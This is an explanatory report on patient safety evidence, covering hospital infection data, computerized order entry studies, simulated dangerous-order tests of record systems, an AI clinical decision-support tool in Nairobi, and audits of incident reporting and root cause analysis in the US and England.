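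CDC has become slower to publish its annual infection figures. It released the 2023 figures in early November 2024, but EIN Presswire's *CDC finds declines in certain health care-associated infections in 2024* dates the next report to January 29, 2026, nearly thirteen months after the end of the year it covers. The delay is not evidence that data collection has suffered, since more than 38,000 facilities still send data and Medicare still requires most hospitals to report. That requirement matters more to the network than the date of an annual report, because when Medicare lifted it in early 2020, gaps appeared in the data.

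Another survey supports the long-term improvement without relying on predicted infections. Nora Chea and colleagues at CDC identified every infection among patients in hospital on a single day in 2023 and compared the result with a similar 2015 survey. HealthDay's *2015 to 2023 Saw Decline in Health Care-Associated Infections in the U.S* (2026) reports that the share of patients with an infection fell from 3.2 to 2.6 percent. In the 151 hospitals that took part both times, a patient's adjusted risk was 27 percent lower in 2023. The surveys were done before and after the pandemic, so they can't be used to measure the reversal, but they make it unlikely that the earlier gains came only from hospitals reporting fewer infections.

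The survey also found many infections that the best-known programmes do not cover. Chea and colleagues estimated that American hospital patients had 518,000 infections in 2023, about 60 percent of them not linked to a device or a procedure. Pneumonia was among the most common kinds, and the network's ratios exclude patients who catch it without ever being on a ventilator.

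## Studies of electronic records and computerized ordering

Hospitals became best at counting infections, but drugs injure more patients. Medication injuries were the largest class of harm in the Massachusetts review of 2018. *To Err Is Human* had recommended computerized order entry to prevent them. With this software, doctors type the prescriptions and test orders they used to write by hand. In 2005 only 5 to 9 percent of American hospitals had fully installed it (Koppel 2005, *Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems*). Nearly all have it now. The software prevents errors, but the evidence that it prevents injuries is weaker, and some installations created dangers that paper did not have.

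### What the software can catch

Suppose a doctor prescribes one milligram of morphine by hand and writes "1.0 mg". If the decimal point is faint, the nurse may read it as 10 mg. With computerized order entry, the doctor enters the drug, dose and times on a screen, and the pharmacy immediately receives a legible order.

The software can also check the order against the patient's record. Basic checks warn the doctor if the patient is allergic to the drug, if it interacts badly with another drug the patient is taking, or if the dose is above the safe limit. Advanced checks use more of the record, for instance to warn that a patient with failing kidneys needs a lower dose.

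Computerized ordering takes place before anyone gives the drug. *A cluster randomized trial evaluating electronic prescribing in an ambulatory care setting* cites a study that traced preventable drug injuries in hospitals to the step where the error occurred. Ordering accounted for 56 percent of them, giving the drug for 34 percent, copying out the order for 6 percent and dispensing for 4 percent. The nurse who set the morphine pump to ten times the prescribed dose was working from a correct order, so computerized ordering would not have prevented her error.

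### Errors prevented and injuries prevented

The early case for order entry rested largely on a 1998 study by David Bates and colleagues. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had written its own ordering software, and the study compared serious medication errors on the same wards before and after the hospital introduced it. The study counted only errors that staff failed to catch before the drug reached the patient.

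| Uncaught serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could have injured the patient but did not | 5.99 | 0.98 | −84% |
| Injured the patient | 4.69 | 3.88 | −17% |
| **Total** | **10.7** | **4.86** | **−55%** |

Almost all of the often-quoted 55 percent fall in serious errors came from near misses, and chance could easily have produced the fall in injuries. Injuries were too rare for the study to detect a moderate improvement, so it does not show that order entry failed to prevent them. But it also does not show that order entry halves the number of patients hurt, which a hospital might reasonably have expected if it installed the software because it "halves serious errors."

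Later research was more encouraging for adults. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a review of studies up to 2013, pooled six studies that counted preventable drug injuries and found about half as many with order entry as with paper (ratio 0.47, confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Medication errors fell by about the same amount. Thirteen of the review's 16 studies compared a hospital before and after it adopted order entry, so a background trend may account for some of the benefit.

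The review left out children, for whom the results were worse. Children's doses depend on weight, which makes them harder to get right. *Children get less safety benefit than adults* covers 627 children at a hospital that had bought a commercial system. Total errors went from 44.7 to 50.9 per 1,000 patient-days, and serious errors that nobody caught went from 23.1 to 20.6. Neither change was statistically significant, although PSNet describes the second as a reduction. Injuries did not fall. Dosing errors, the most common kind, did not fall either, even though the system had features designed to prevent them.

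### Twenty-two new risks

Ross Koppel, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, was interviewing junior doctors at a hospital about stress and prescribing errors when the ordering software came up as a source of mistakes. He and his colleagues then shadowed doctors and nurses, held focus groups and surveyed 261 of the hospital's junior doctors. *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (Koppel, Metlay and colleagues, 2005) lists 22 ways in which the software made errors more likely.

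One problem was that the ordering screen listed each drug in the units the pharmacy stocked. If the usual dose was 20 or 30 milligrams and the pharmacy stocked 10-milligram tablets, the screen showed 10, and a doctor who rarely prescribed the drug could mistake that for the normal dose. In the previous three months, 73 percent of the doctors had used the screen to work out a low dose for an unfamiliar drug.

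Errors also came from splitting one patient's information across many screens. Seeing all of a patient's drugs could take up to 20 screens. Starting a drug and stopping one were separate tasks, so a doctor who changed a prescription from every eight hours to every six also had to find and cancel the old order, or the patient would get both. Half of the doctors said that, at least once in those three months, the fragmented display had delayed them by several hours in cancelling a drug.

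Some risks arose because the software had only partly replaced paper records. Antibiotic orders lapsed after about three days unless a specialist renewed them, and the reminder was a sticker on the paper chart. Doctors now ordered drugs from the electronic chart, so they did not see the sticker. Five in six doctors had noticed a patient go without an antibiotic because renewal was unintentionally delayed.

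Supporters of electronic records quickly criticized the study. Their main objection, American Medical News (2005) reports, was that it covered only one hospital and a system first developed in the late 1960s, which the hospital no longer used. Carolyn Clancy of AHRQ also cautioned against applying the results to the whole industry. Koppel and colleagues had already written that the product had at times held as much as 60 percent of the market and that they had no reason to think it worse than others.

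The more serious limit is that the researchers counted risks that doctors recalled, not injuries. They did not compare the software with paper orders, which had their own errors. The hospital's pharmacists also reviewed every order and rejected about 4 percent. The study therefore cannot show that order entry did more harm than good, but it does show that a hospital could run such a system for years without fixing flaws that the researchers considered easy to correct. They blamed this partly on managers who trusted incomplete error reports and on staff who were used to working around problems.

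### Pittsburgh, Seattle and Stanford

In October 2002 the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced a commercial order entry system hospital-wide in six days. Han, Carcillo and colleagues expected to find that it had saved lives among children transferred from other hospitals, who often arrive critically ill. *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (2005) reports that the death rate among these children rose from 2.8 percent (39 of 1,394) before the change to 6.6 percent (36 of 548) in the five months afterwards. At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died.

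After adjustment for how sick the children were, the odds of death were 3.3 times as high with the new system (confidence interval 1.9 to 5.6). The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) notes that the five months ran from autumn to spring, when children tend to be sicker, but a comparison with the same months a year earlier gave a similar result. The researchers said their design could not prove cause and effect.

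They did have a plausible explanation, which was delay:

1. Staff could no longer enter orders for a child on the way to the hospital, because the system did not accept orders for patients who had not arrived.
2. A written order took seconds. Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, told Relias Media that an order for a child in intensive care could take 10 to 20 clicks, and the hospital had no working order sets (ready-made groups of orders) to shorten the job.
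3. A nurse had to activate each order, and a pharmacist had to process it. While the pharmacist had the record open, the doctor could not add to it.
4. Nurses had been able to take drugs from a cabinet near the bed. The hospital had moved its drugs to the pharmacy, so they had to wait.

Most of these steps are meant to prevent mistakes, and a delay of a few minutes does not matter for most patients. An earlier study at the same Pittsburgh hospital had found fewer drug injuries after the change, so if the hospital had tracked only the harm the software was meant to reduce, it would have recorded a success.

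Seattle's children's hospital installed the same system with the benefit of Pittsburgh's experience. PSNet's *Computerized provider order entry implementation* describes what the two hospitals worked out together. Seattle wrote standard order sets in advance, kept a way to get drugs outside the system in emergencies, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Deaths in its paediatric intensive care unit did not rise in the 13 months after the change.

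Stanford's children's hospital also studied earlier adopters before switching to computerized order entry in November 2007. Longhurst and colleagues reported that over the next 18 months deaths fell by 20 percent after adjustment, about 36 fewer than expected. The confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 40 percent, so the true effect could have been close to zero. *Finally, some good news about CPOE*, in Today's Hospitalist, calls the work the first study to link order entry to lower mortality. *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that deaths had already dropped after the hospital introduced rapid response teams in 2005, and Stanford Medicine (2010) acknowledged that other programmes may have contributed.

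Stanford also switched the whole hospital at once, so the speed of Pittsburgh's rollout cannot be the full explanation. Preparation seems to matter more, especially whether a nurse can still get a drug quickly for a dying child. But the studies are hard to compare because the Pittsburgh study followed transferred children anywhere in the hospital, the Seattle study followed everyone in one unit, and the Stanford study counted all the hospital's patients. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, asked seven experts about the Pittsburgh and Seattle results, and they concluded that the two studies were "almost non-comparable".

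*Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients*, which found no change in deaths at an emergency department, cites an argument by Dean Sittig and colleagues that order entry fails mainly because it disrupts routines that staff have built up over years. Five months may have been too short for Pittsburgh's staff to build new ones. If so, the rise in children's deaths there would have been temporary.

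In a sense this is a good example of reactive learning, since one hospital failed, investigated, and told others, who changed their plans. But the others learned of the problem through a journal article, which depended on researchers comparing death rates before and after the ordering system was introduced. An incident report is unlikely to have started the process, because children transferred from other hospitals were often critically ill, and a nurse who saw one die after a slow order could not have known that the death rate among them had more than doubled.

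### Fake patients and dangerous orders

The US government began paying hospitals to adopt electronic records after a 2009 law, and the program eventually distributed more than $30 billion. The government certified the products but not how each hospital set them up. The Leapfrog Group, which publishes hospital safety ratings, has offered a test of the installed software since then.

*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of whether hospital record systems catch dangerous drug orders. A hospital downloads a set of invented patients, with diagnoses and laboratory results, and admits them to its real record system. A clinician then prescribes drugs for them from a list of test orders and writes down every warning that appears. Many of the orders would seriously harm a real patient, and the designers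 took almost all of these from cases in which patients were injured or died. The list also includes a few harmless orders to identify software that warns about everything. The hospital has six hours to finish, and its score is the share of dangerous orders that set off a warning or a block.

| Average share of dangerous orders caught | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
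| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
| Drugs the patient is allergic to | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| Drugs unsafe with the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |

After nearly a decade of heavy investment, about a third of the dangerous orders still went through without a warning. The figures probably overstate how well American hospitals perform, because the test was voluntary and hospitals that care about safety are more likely to take it. But participation grew from 157 hospitals in 2009 to 1,812 in 2018. If the early participants cared unusually strongly about safety, the typical hospital improved more than the averages suggest.

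The test measures warnings rather than injuries. Classen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which hospitals had four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every extra five points on the test. That relationship cannot hold everywhere, because the rise in scores from 2009 to 2018 would then mean about nine fewer injuries per 100 admissions. The Massachusetts reviewers found only about eight preventable injuries of every kind per 100 admissions in 2018. Higher scores may well go with safer care, but a good part of the link probably reflects other differences between high-scoring and low-scoring hospitals.

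Average scores for the main vendors ranged from 53 to 67 percent, but the choice of vendor explained only about 10 percent of the variation between hospitals, so buying a different product would not have closed the gap. For each of the nine leading vendors, at least one hospital using its software had a perfect score.

*Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) examined Medi-Span, a widely used drug database that generates the warnings in ordering systems. With every warning switched on, the database scored 94 percent. Hospitals that used it averaged 65.7 percent in 2018, and the lowest scored 24.2 percent. The database caught all the orders that were unsafe for the patient's age and all those that could kill, while the hospitals caught 22 percent and 81 percent of them, respectively. Two of the researchers work for the company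 that sells Medi-Span, which has an interest in showing that the fault lies elsewhere. Still, the range of scores among hospitals with the same product is hard to explain except by how they set it up.

### Warnings that doctors dismiss

The database's 94 percent comes from showing every possible alert, but hospitals had a reason for switching warnings off. A doctor who sees a warning on most prescriptions soon stops reading them. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research on drug safety alerts and found that clinicians dismissed the warning and went ahead in 49 to 96 percent of cases.

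Doctors are often right to dismiss an alert. A patient may have taken two interacting drugs together for years without trouble, for example, or a recorded allergy may have been only an upset stomach. Karen Nanji and colleagues reported in 2018 that doctors overrode 73 percent of the allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug warnings for hospital inpatients, and that about 60 percent of those overrides were appropriate. Out of every 100 warnings, doctors accepted 27, rightly dismissed about 44 and wrongly dismissed about 29.

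Doctors sometimes dismiss important alerts, partly because other alerts are useless. Silencing more alerts may lead doctors to read the rest more carefully, but some dangerous orders will then raise no alert. Keeping more alerts flags more of those orders, though doctors are less likely to heed the warnings. The Leapfrog test gives a hospital full credit for showing a warning, whether or not its doctors usually heed it, so even a high score can overstate the protection.

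Bates and Singh wrote in 2018 that recent data suggested this kind of support was not delivering the benefits found in the earlier studies and might be having no effect. This was a striking concession from Bates, who had led the best known of those studies. Staff at the Boston hospital had developed their own software and could adjust it to their wards. Most hospitals later bought a commercial product, many while working to qualify for a federal payment.

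### Orders that went nowhere

In October 2020 the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the country's largest hospital system, replaced its own record system at its hospital in Spokane, Washington, with one from Cerner, a company that Oracle later bought. In July 2022 the department's Inspector General reported that the new system had been losing orders without showing doctors a warning.

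When a doctor ordered a scan, a referral or a follow-up visit, the software had to match the order to a destination. Orders it could not match went into a holding area that investigators called the unknown queue, and the doctor got no alert. Cerner had not told the hospital's staff that the queue existed, so nobody was checking it. More than 11,000 orders had ended up there by June 2021, and the department's reviewers concluded that the failures had harmed at least 149 patients. One was a homeless man at risk of suicide, whose psychiatrist had ordered a follow-up appointment that nobody scheduled. He later called a crisis line with a plan to kill himself and was taken to hospital.

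When a clerk loses a paper request, it affects one patient, and the doctor can ask the clerk about it. For eight months, the software lost every order that met the same condition, without alerting anyone. Reviewers recognized harm from roughly one lost order in 75, so almost every individual loss looked like an ordinary delay, if anyone noticed it at all.

The department stopped installing the system at new hospitals in April 2023, except at a hospital near Chicago that it shares with the military, which switched in 2024. In 2025 it announced that installations would resume in 2026 at 13 sites, beginning with four in Michigan.

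Bates and Singh write that health information technology "invariably introduces new problems", and the cases above support this. Most of the new problems had no counterpart in paper systems. Ordering software spread a patient's drugs across 20 screens and refused orders for a child who was still in the ambulance. Koppel found such failures by watching people work, and Han by counting deaths in a group that nobody had expected the software to endanger. Hospitals could not have found them by checking whether the old errors had gone away.

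This is a reason to keep checking for harm after a fix is installed, but only a weak reason to avoid making fixes. Hospitals in Seattle and at Stanford installed order entry without a rise in deaths, and the pooled studies of adults suggest that it prevented injuries. With the simulated orders, a hospital can also look for problems before a patient is harmed. In an afternoon, it can test whether its own software would allow a dangerous combination that a patient was once given.

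### Artificial intelligence in the record

Hospitals are now adding language models to their record systems, often to write up notes from recorded conversations. Most studies of these tools measure the time they save. One study that measured errors comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda worked with OpenAI on a model that reads the record during a visit and checks the clinician's decisions. The model shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice that the clinician can ignore, and red for a possible danger. Only red interrupts the visit.

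Their 2025 report covers 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Outside doctors reviewed a sample and judged that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who reported feeling better did not differ significantly between the groups. As in Boston in 1998, clinicians made fewer errors, but researchers could not confirm that fewer patients came to harm. OpenAI supplied the model and helped write the report, so an independent replication would be useful.

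Clinicians at first left more than a third of the tool's red warnings unresolved, a problem older alerts also had. The share fell to about a fifth after Penda's managers coached the clinicians individually and tracked how they responded.

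## Audits of incident reporting and of the investigations that follow

Most of the studies described so far measured harm without using hospitals' own reporting systems. The Inspector General of the US health department has twice used such measurements to test those systems. Auditors started with harms that independent reviewers had found in patients' records, then asked each hospital whether it had known about the harm and what it had done in response. The results cover each step of reactive learning, from the injury to the report, the investigation and the fix.

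### From 100 harms to eight changes

The newer audit, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025), began with the 299 harms that reviewers had found among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018. In 2023 the auditors surveyed the hospitals about each harm, and 154 hospitals answered for 266 of the harms. The auditors counted a harm as "captured" if it appeared in the hospital's incident reporting system or in any other system the hospital used to look for harm. Hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 harms (35 percent) and missed 49 percent. The auditors could not tell whether the remaining 16 percent had been captured.

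News reports differ on the share of captured harms that hospitals investigated. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* says that hospitals captured 94 harms and investigated only 17, which would be 18 percent. But Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that the auditors had enough information about only 48 of the 94. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those 48, or 35 percent, and 11 of the 17 investigations led to a change. Multiplying the rates of capture, investigation and change gives a rough estimate of the share of harms that lead to a change.

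| Step | Figures from the audit | Share that pass | Left from 100 harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers find the harm | 266 | | 100 |
| The hospital captures it | 94 of 266 | 35% | 35 |
| The hospital investigates it | 17 of 48 | 35% | about 12 |
| The hospital changes something | 11 of 17 | 65% | about 8 |

The estimate that hospitals investigated 12 harms in 100 assumes that they investigated the 46 captured harms with too little information at the same rate as the 48 with enough. If they investigated none of those 46, the estimate falls to 6, and if they investigated all of them, it rises to 24. Counting the unclear 16 percent as captured would raise the estimate from 12 to about 18. Even under generous assumptions, hospitals investigated the causes of fewer than half of the harms.

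When hospitals investigated an incident, they made changes about two-thirds of the time. These included staff training and closer monitoring, so the changes were not necessarily strong.

Hospitals missed harms most often because staff did not think of them as harms. They gave this reason for 46 percent of the missed harms, and often described them as known complications or side effects. For example, a nurse who gives naloxone to a patient on morphine could easily see the slowed breathing as an effect of morphine, not something to report. In another 20 percent of cases, staff could not tell the harm from the patient's disease. In 16 or 18 percent (news reports differ), recording that kind of event was not standard practice. Only 8 percent were harms that hospitals conceded their systems should have caught.

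Hospitals were no more likely to capture serious harms than temporary ones. They missed harms from surgery and other procedures more often than other harms, and Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) reports that teaching hospitals missed more harms than other hospitals. Hospitals gave much the same reasons for not investigating the harms they had captured. They thought the harm was unpreventable or expected, or they already knew the cause and had dealt with it.

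That last reason is sometimes a good one. If a patient gets a rash from an antibiotic she had never taken before, investigators have little to find out. But if a ward treats every morphine overdose as a known side effect, its staff will never learn that their pump accepts ten times the prescribed dose.

### The 2012 audit

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), an earlier audit of similar questions, found that hospitals had missed 86 percent of the harms to patients discharged in October 2008. The two audits are not directly comparable, so the newer figure of 49 percent does not by itself show a large improvement.

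| | Patients of October 2008 | Patients of October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms with an answer from the hospital | 293 of 302 | 266 of 299 |
| What counted as capture | Incident reporting systems, including infection and wound logs | Incident reporting or any other surveillance system |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 253 (86%) | 49% |
| Unclear | No such category | 16% |
| Investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of 48 |
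| Led to a change | 5 of 40 | 11 of 48 |

The newer miss rate depends on the harms in the unclear category, and would be 65 percent if hospitals had missed all of them. Comparing the captured shares avoids this problem, and the newer share, 35 percent, is still two and a half times the earlier 14 percent.

A bigger problem is that the newer audit accepted more ways of finding a harm. Hospitals had picked up 54 percent of the captured harms through reviews of medical records and 40 percent through real-time patient monitoring, such as automated alerts. Neither method depends on a nurse or doctor deciding to file a report. The older audit asked only about incident reporting systems, although it did include some specialized logs, which supplied 11 of its 40 captured harms. The rise therefore probably reflects both the wider question and real improvement in how well hospitals find harm. The Inspector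 General's staff write only that hospitals "may have improved" at capturing it.

The Betsy Lehman Center (2025), a Massachusetts state agency, still estimated that hospitals miss over 85 percent of harm events. The center was arguing for software that searches electronic records for harm, so it had a reason to prefer a higher figure. But the other evidence supports a similar miss rate for voluntary staff reports. Classen's comparison in three hospitals found that such reports caught an even smaller share of events.

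Hospitals investigated 70 percent of the harms they captured in the 2012 audit, which used 2008 data, and 35 percent in the 2025 audit, which used 2018 data. But they captured a larger share of harms in 2018, so the share of all harms investigated was about 10 percent in 2008 and about 12 percent in 2018, too small a difference to be meaningful in samples of this size. Hospitals seem to have found more harm without gaining more capacity to investigate it. The share that led to a change rose from 2 to 8 percent, but the 2012 audit counted only changes to policy or practice, and the 2025 audit may have used a looser test.

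In the older audit, staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 harms related to catheters. Someone usually sees a fall happen, and hospitals train staff to report falls. Staff had reported only 2 of the 18 most serious harms, those that ended in death or permanent disability. The 16 they did not report included four deaths from bleeding after doses of blood thinners. The most common reasons managers gave for a missing report were that there had been no visible error and that the harm was an expected outcome.

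All 34 hospitals that had captured a harm told the auditors they expected staff to report every injury, but none had a list of what to report. When auditors described particular harms, managers admitted that staff would probably not have recognized most of them. Managers thought staff should have known to report a quarter of all harms. Even if staff had reported all of those, the hospitals would have captured only 38 percent of harms, up from 14 percent.

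People outside the hospital were unlikely to notice the gaps. American hospitals must track adverse events to take part in Medicare, and most demonstrate this by passing an accreditor's inspection. The three accrediting bodies told the auditors that their inspectors look at how hospitals use the information they collect, and would examine the reporting system only if something else pointed to a problem. A hospital where staff report 4 of every 100 injuries could therefore pass by showing that it had handled those four well.

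### Reports the law required

Hospitals must also report some harms to an outside body. *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (Maxwell, 2025), a companion memo by the deputy inspector general, checks the 94 captured harms against federal and state rules. The rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and hospitals had reported 5.

Nine of the 15 events were infections that hospitals had to report to CDC's surveillance network, and they reported four. State laws required hospitals to report eight events, and they reported one, a case of bleeding that caused permanent brain injury. (Two events came under both rules.) Two of the seven events that hospitals didn't report to a state contributed to patients' deaths. In one, a patient waited five days for surgery while tissue in the intestine died.

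Confusion seems to explain some of the unreported events. One hospital did not report a *C. difficile* infection because staff believed the patient had it before admission, but the auditors' doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Some hospitals could not say whether they had reported an event, and the auditors counted those events as unreported, so hospitals may have reported slightly more than 5 of the 15. But the overall reporting rate may be lower, because the memo covers only harms that hospitals had captured. An earlier audit of the 2008 patients counted all harms, and found that state rules covered 35 of 293 and that hospitals had reported 3.

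The missing infection reports are also relevant to the CDC figures, because even mandatory reports with a standard definition depend on someone applying the definition correctly. Nine cases are far too few to estimate how many infections the network misses, and a steady shortfall would not distort the trend.

Hospitals had voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79 captured harms to outside groups, such as accreditors and professional bodies. Reports to Patient Safety Organizations are confidential by law, so the auditors could not count them.

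HHS OIG's 2025 recommendations resemble those of 2012, when it asked AHRQ and CMS to write a list of harms that staff should report. In 2025 it asked the two agencies to agree on common definitions of harm, and asked CMS to use its quality contractors to help hospitals find the weak points in their systems. As of August 2026, HHS OIG listed both recommendations as open and not implemented. It had also asked CMS to have inspectors give priority to the requirement that hospitals track and act on harm. CMS neither accepted nor rejected that recommendation, and HHS OIG closed it in November 2025, also not implemented. One recommendation from 2012, on guidance for accreditors, stayed open until July 2024, when HHS OIG marked it as superseded.

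### Three million reports in England

England built a single national system that collects reports from every hospital, as the Institute of Medicine had wanted for the United States. The National Reporting and Learning System began in 2003 and closed in June 2024, replaced by NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE) service*. By then, staff were filing well over two million reports a year. NHS England's *Overview of patient safety event recording systems* now gives a figure of about three million a year.

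These numbers are a poor measure of how much harm the system misses. In 2007 Ali Baba-Akbari Sari and colleagues reviewed 1,006 admissions to one large English hospital and found 110 in which a safety incident had harmed the patient. The hospital's reporting system had picked up 6 of the 110. American studies found a similar share, although England had by then put far more effort into national reporting.

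Most of the incidents that staff report are minor. In the first quarter of 2026, 94.2 percent involved low or no physical harm, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Patient safety event data quarterly publication*. If that share applied to three million reports a year, about 174,000 would describe more serious harm. Spending an hour on each of those would take around 100 full-time staff, and NHS England has never had nearly that many people for this work. Its clinicians concentrate on reports of death and severe harm, and look for new hazards that justify a national alert.

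Carl Macrae, a British psychologist who studies safety, argued in 2016 that health care had copied the visible part of aviation's system, collecting reports, but neglected investigation. The experts whom Imogen Mitchell and colleagues interviewed in the same year similarly complained that reports received too little analysis and led to too little action, and that doctors took little part.

The new service shares some of the old one's limits. Hospitals' contracts now require them to connect to it, but reporting remains largely voluntary except for deaths and severe harm that fall under other rules, according to NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report*. The change of system also interrupted official statistics, which NHS England stopped publishing in October 2022 and resumed in April 2025, so outsiders could not follow the trend in between. In early 2026, 75 organizations were still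 reporting under two versions of the classification at once, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)*. Serious incidents were also still going into a separate, older database.

In 2022 NHS England also changed what hospitals must do after an incident. Under the earlier framework, hospitals had to investigate every incident that met the definition of "serious", usually through a root cause analysis due within 60 working days. They produced thousands of these analyses, and many were poor. The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework removed this automatic requirement. Each hospital now studies its own record, decides which kinds of incident it could learn something new from, and investigates a few of those thoroughly. It can respond to the rest more quickly, for example through a short discussion among the staff involved. This is a sensible answer to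 a shortage of investigators. The risk is that a hospital may decide, as many in the American audits did, that it already understands its most common harms.

### An independent investigator

The deepest investigations in England come from a separate body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). The government set it up in 2017 with a plan for up to 30 investigations a year, about one for every 100,000 reports. It took its current name and became independent by law in October 2023. It studies a hazard across many hospitals and does not assign blame. Most of what staff tell its investigators is protected from disclosure, an arrangement known as the safe space.

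In July 2025 a government review by Penny Dash found too many overlapping safety bodies and proposed moving HSSIB into the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. In May 2026 the health department's fact sheet *Health Bill* (DHSC, 2026) confirmed the plan. HSSIB (2026) wanted its investigations kept separate from the regulator's work so that patients and staff would keep trusting them.

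A nurse might tell an investigator that her ward routinely skips a check on its pumps, because the investigator cannot use it against her. If the investigator works for the inspector, she has reason to say less. Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'* quotes the inspector's evidence to Parliament that it might hold information about a risk to patients "on which we cannot take action". The MP who opened a Commons debate in July, recorded in Hansard's *Patient Safety Review* (2026), argued that the Dash review had never made the case for abolishing a body less than three years old.

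The government gave way in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026), and DHSC rewrote its fact sheet to say that the bill would preserve HSSIB's current status. The bill had passed from the Commons to the Lords by mid-November, according to the law firm Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026). It would still abolish NHS England, which runs the national reporting service, and give most of that body's work to DHSC and ministers.

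### What root cause analysis recommends

When a hospital does investigate a serious event, it usually conducts a root cause analysis. A small team interviews the staff involved, reconstructs what happened, asks what made it possible and recommends changes.

Some recommendations are much more likely to work than others. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) ranks them by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing. After the morphine overdose, a team could recommend a refresher course for the nurse and her colleagues, which is weak because another tired nurse can make the same mistake. A checklist for setting up pumps is somewhat better, and a pump that blocks the dose is a strong option.

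Peter Hibbert and colleagues (2018) applied a scale of this kind to 227 root cause analyses from public hospitals in Victoria, Australia. The investigating teams had made 1,137 recommendations, of which 8 percent were strong, 44 percent medium and 48 percent weak. They had made no strong recommendation in 72 percent of the analyses. Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues (2017) read 302 analyses that one American teaching hospital had completed over eight years. Only 106 proposed solutions, and more than half of the solutions were training, changes to a process, or reminders of an existing policy.

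The preference for training is understandable, since a ward can arrange a course by itself within the deadline. A hospital cannot redesign a pump, and buying new ones takes money and perhaps a year. Investigators may also follow the procedure but stop before they find the cause. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events*, by the management writer Mark Graban, gives one anecdote about a laboratory that lost three tissue specimens in one day. The first analysis concluded that the technician needed retraining. The laboratory's director went to look and found too few staff, an artificial deadline, and no way to tell other departments that the team was short-handed.

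Hospitals also fail to carry out some of their own recommendations. Peter Mills and colleagues (2005) followed up on VA hospitals' analyses of patient falls, each of which covered several falls. The hospitals had fully carried out about three fifths of the recommended actions and partly carried out another fifth. About a third of the hospitals reported fewer falls afterwards, but that could easily be due to chance.

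Kellogg and colleagues found that several kinds of event recurred in their hospital even after teams had analysed them. England has a list of "never events", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body or a sponge left inside a patient, and expects every one to prompt a serious response. Hospitals have still reported roughly 350 to 500 a year over the past decade, with no clear decline. This is a very low rate, since surgeons in England do millions of operations, and hospitals may have become more honest about reporting. But if hospitals had found causes they could fix through thousands of investigations into the same short list of mistakes, the number should have fallen.

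In 2020 Jimmy Martin-Delgado and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of root cause analysis. Only two showed that patients had become safer as a result. The reviewers concluded that the method is useful for finding causes but not for putting effective measures in place. Most of the studies were not designed to measure outcomes, so the low count mainly reflects a lack of evidence and does not prove that the method fails.

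### The case for reports

Defenders of incident reporting say that critics judge it by the wrong standard, because its purpose is to find hazards and a hospital can learn why patients fall without a report of every fall. For a rare hazard, a national system can work even when staff report few of the injuries. Suppose a badly labelled drug injures 50 patients a year across a country and staff report 14 percent of such injuries. The system would receive seven reports a year on average, and the chance that nobody reports any of the injuries is about one in 2,000. Staff at a single hospital would see one case at most and would probably take it for bad luck.

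This argument is partly right, but it assumes that someone will notice seven reports among three million and that staff are equally likely to report any kind of harm. The falls and catheter examples show that staff are not, so a hazard that looks like a normal complication may produce no reports.

Sometimes an incident report leads to changes at other hospitals. In 2005 a nurse in a Pennsylvania hospital put a yellow wristband on a patient. Yellow meant "do not resuscitate" there, but at another hospital where she worked it meant that staff should not use that arm for needles. When the patient's heart stopped, the team nearly let the patient die before a colleague noticed the mistake. The hospital reported the near miss to the state's Patient Safety Authority, which surveyed other hospitals and found that most used coloured wristbands but did not agree on what the colours meant. The authority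 published a warning that December. Pennsylvania hospitals worked out a common set of colours, and many other states followed within a few years.

Almost everything about this case suits a reporting system. Nobody was injured, so a review of records for harm would have found nothing. No single hospital could have seen the problem, because each hospital's colours made sense on their own. The remedy was also cheap and relied on standardization rather than memory.

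By 2008, England's National Patient Safety Agency had received 498 reports over four years of patients given the wrong dose of midazolam, a sedative. Three of those patients had died. Some hospitals stocked strong vials that held several times the dose needed for a minor procedure, and the agency told hospitals to restrict the strong vials to places such as intensive care. Chris Flood and colleagues (2015) later found that hospitals had shifted their purchases from the strong vials to the weak ones, a change in stock similar to moving potassium chloride off the wards.

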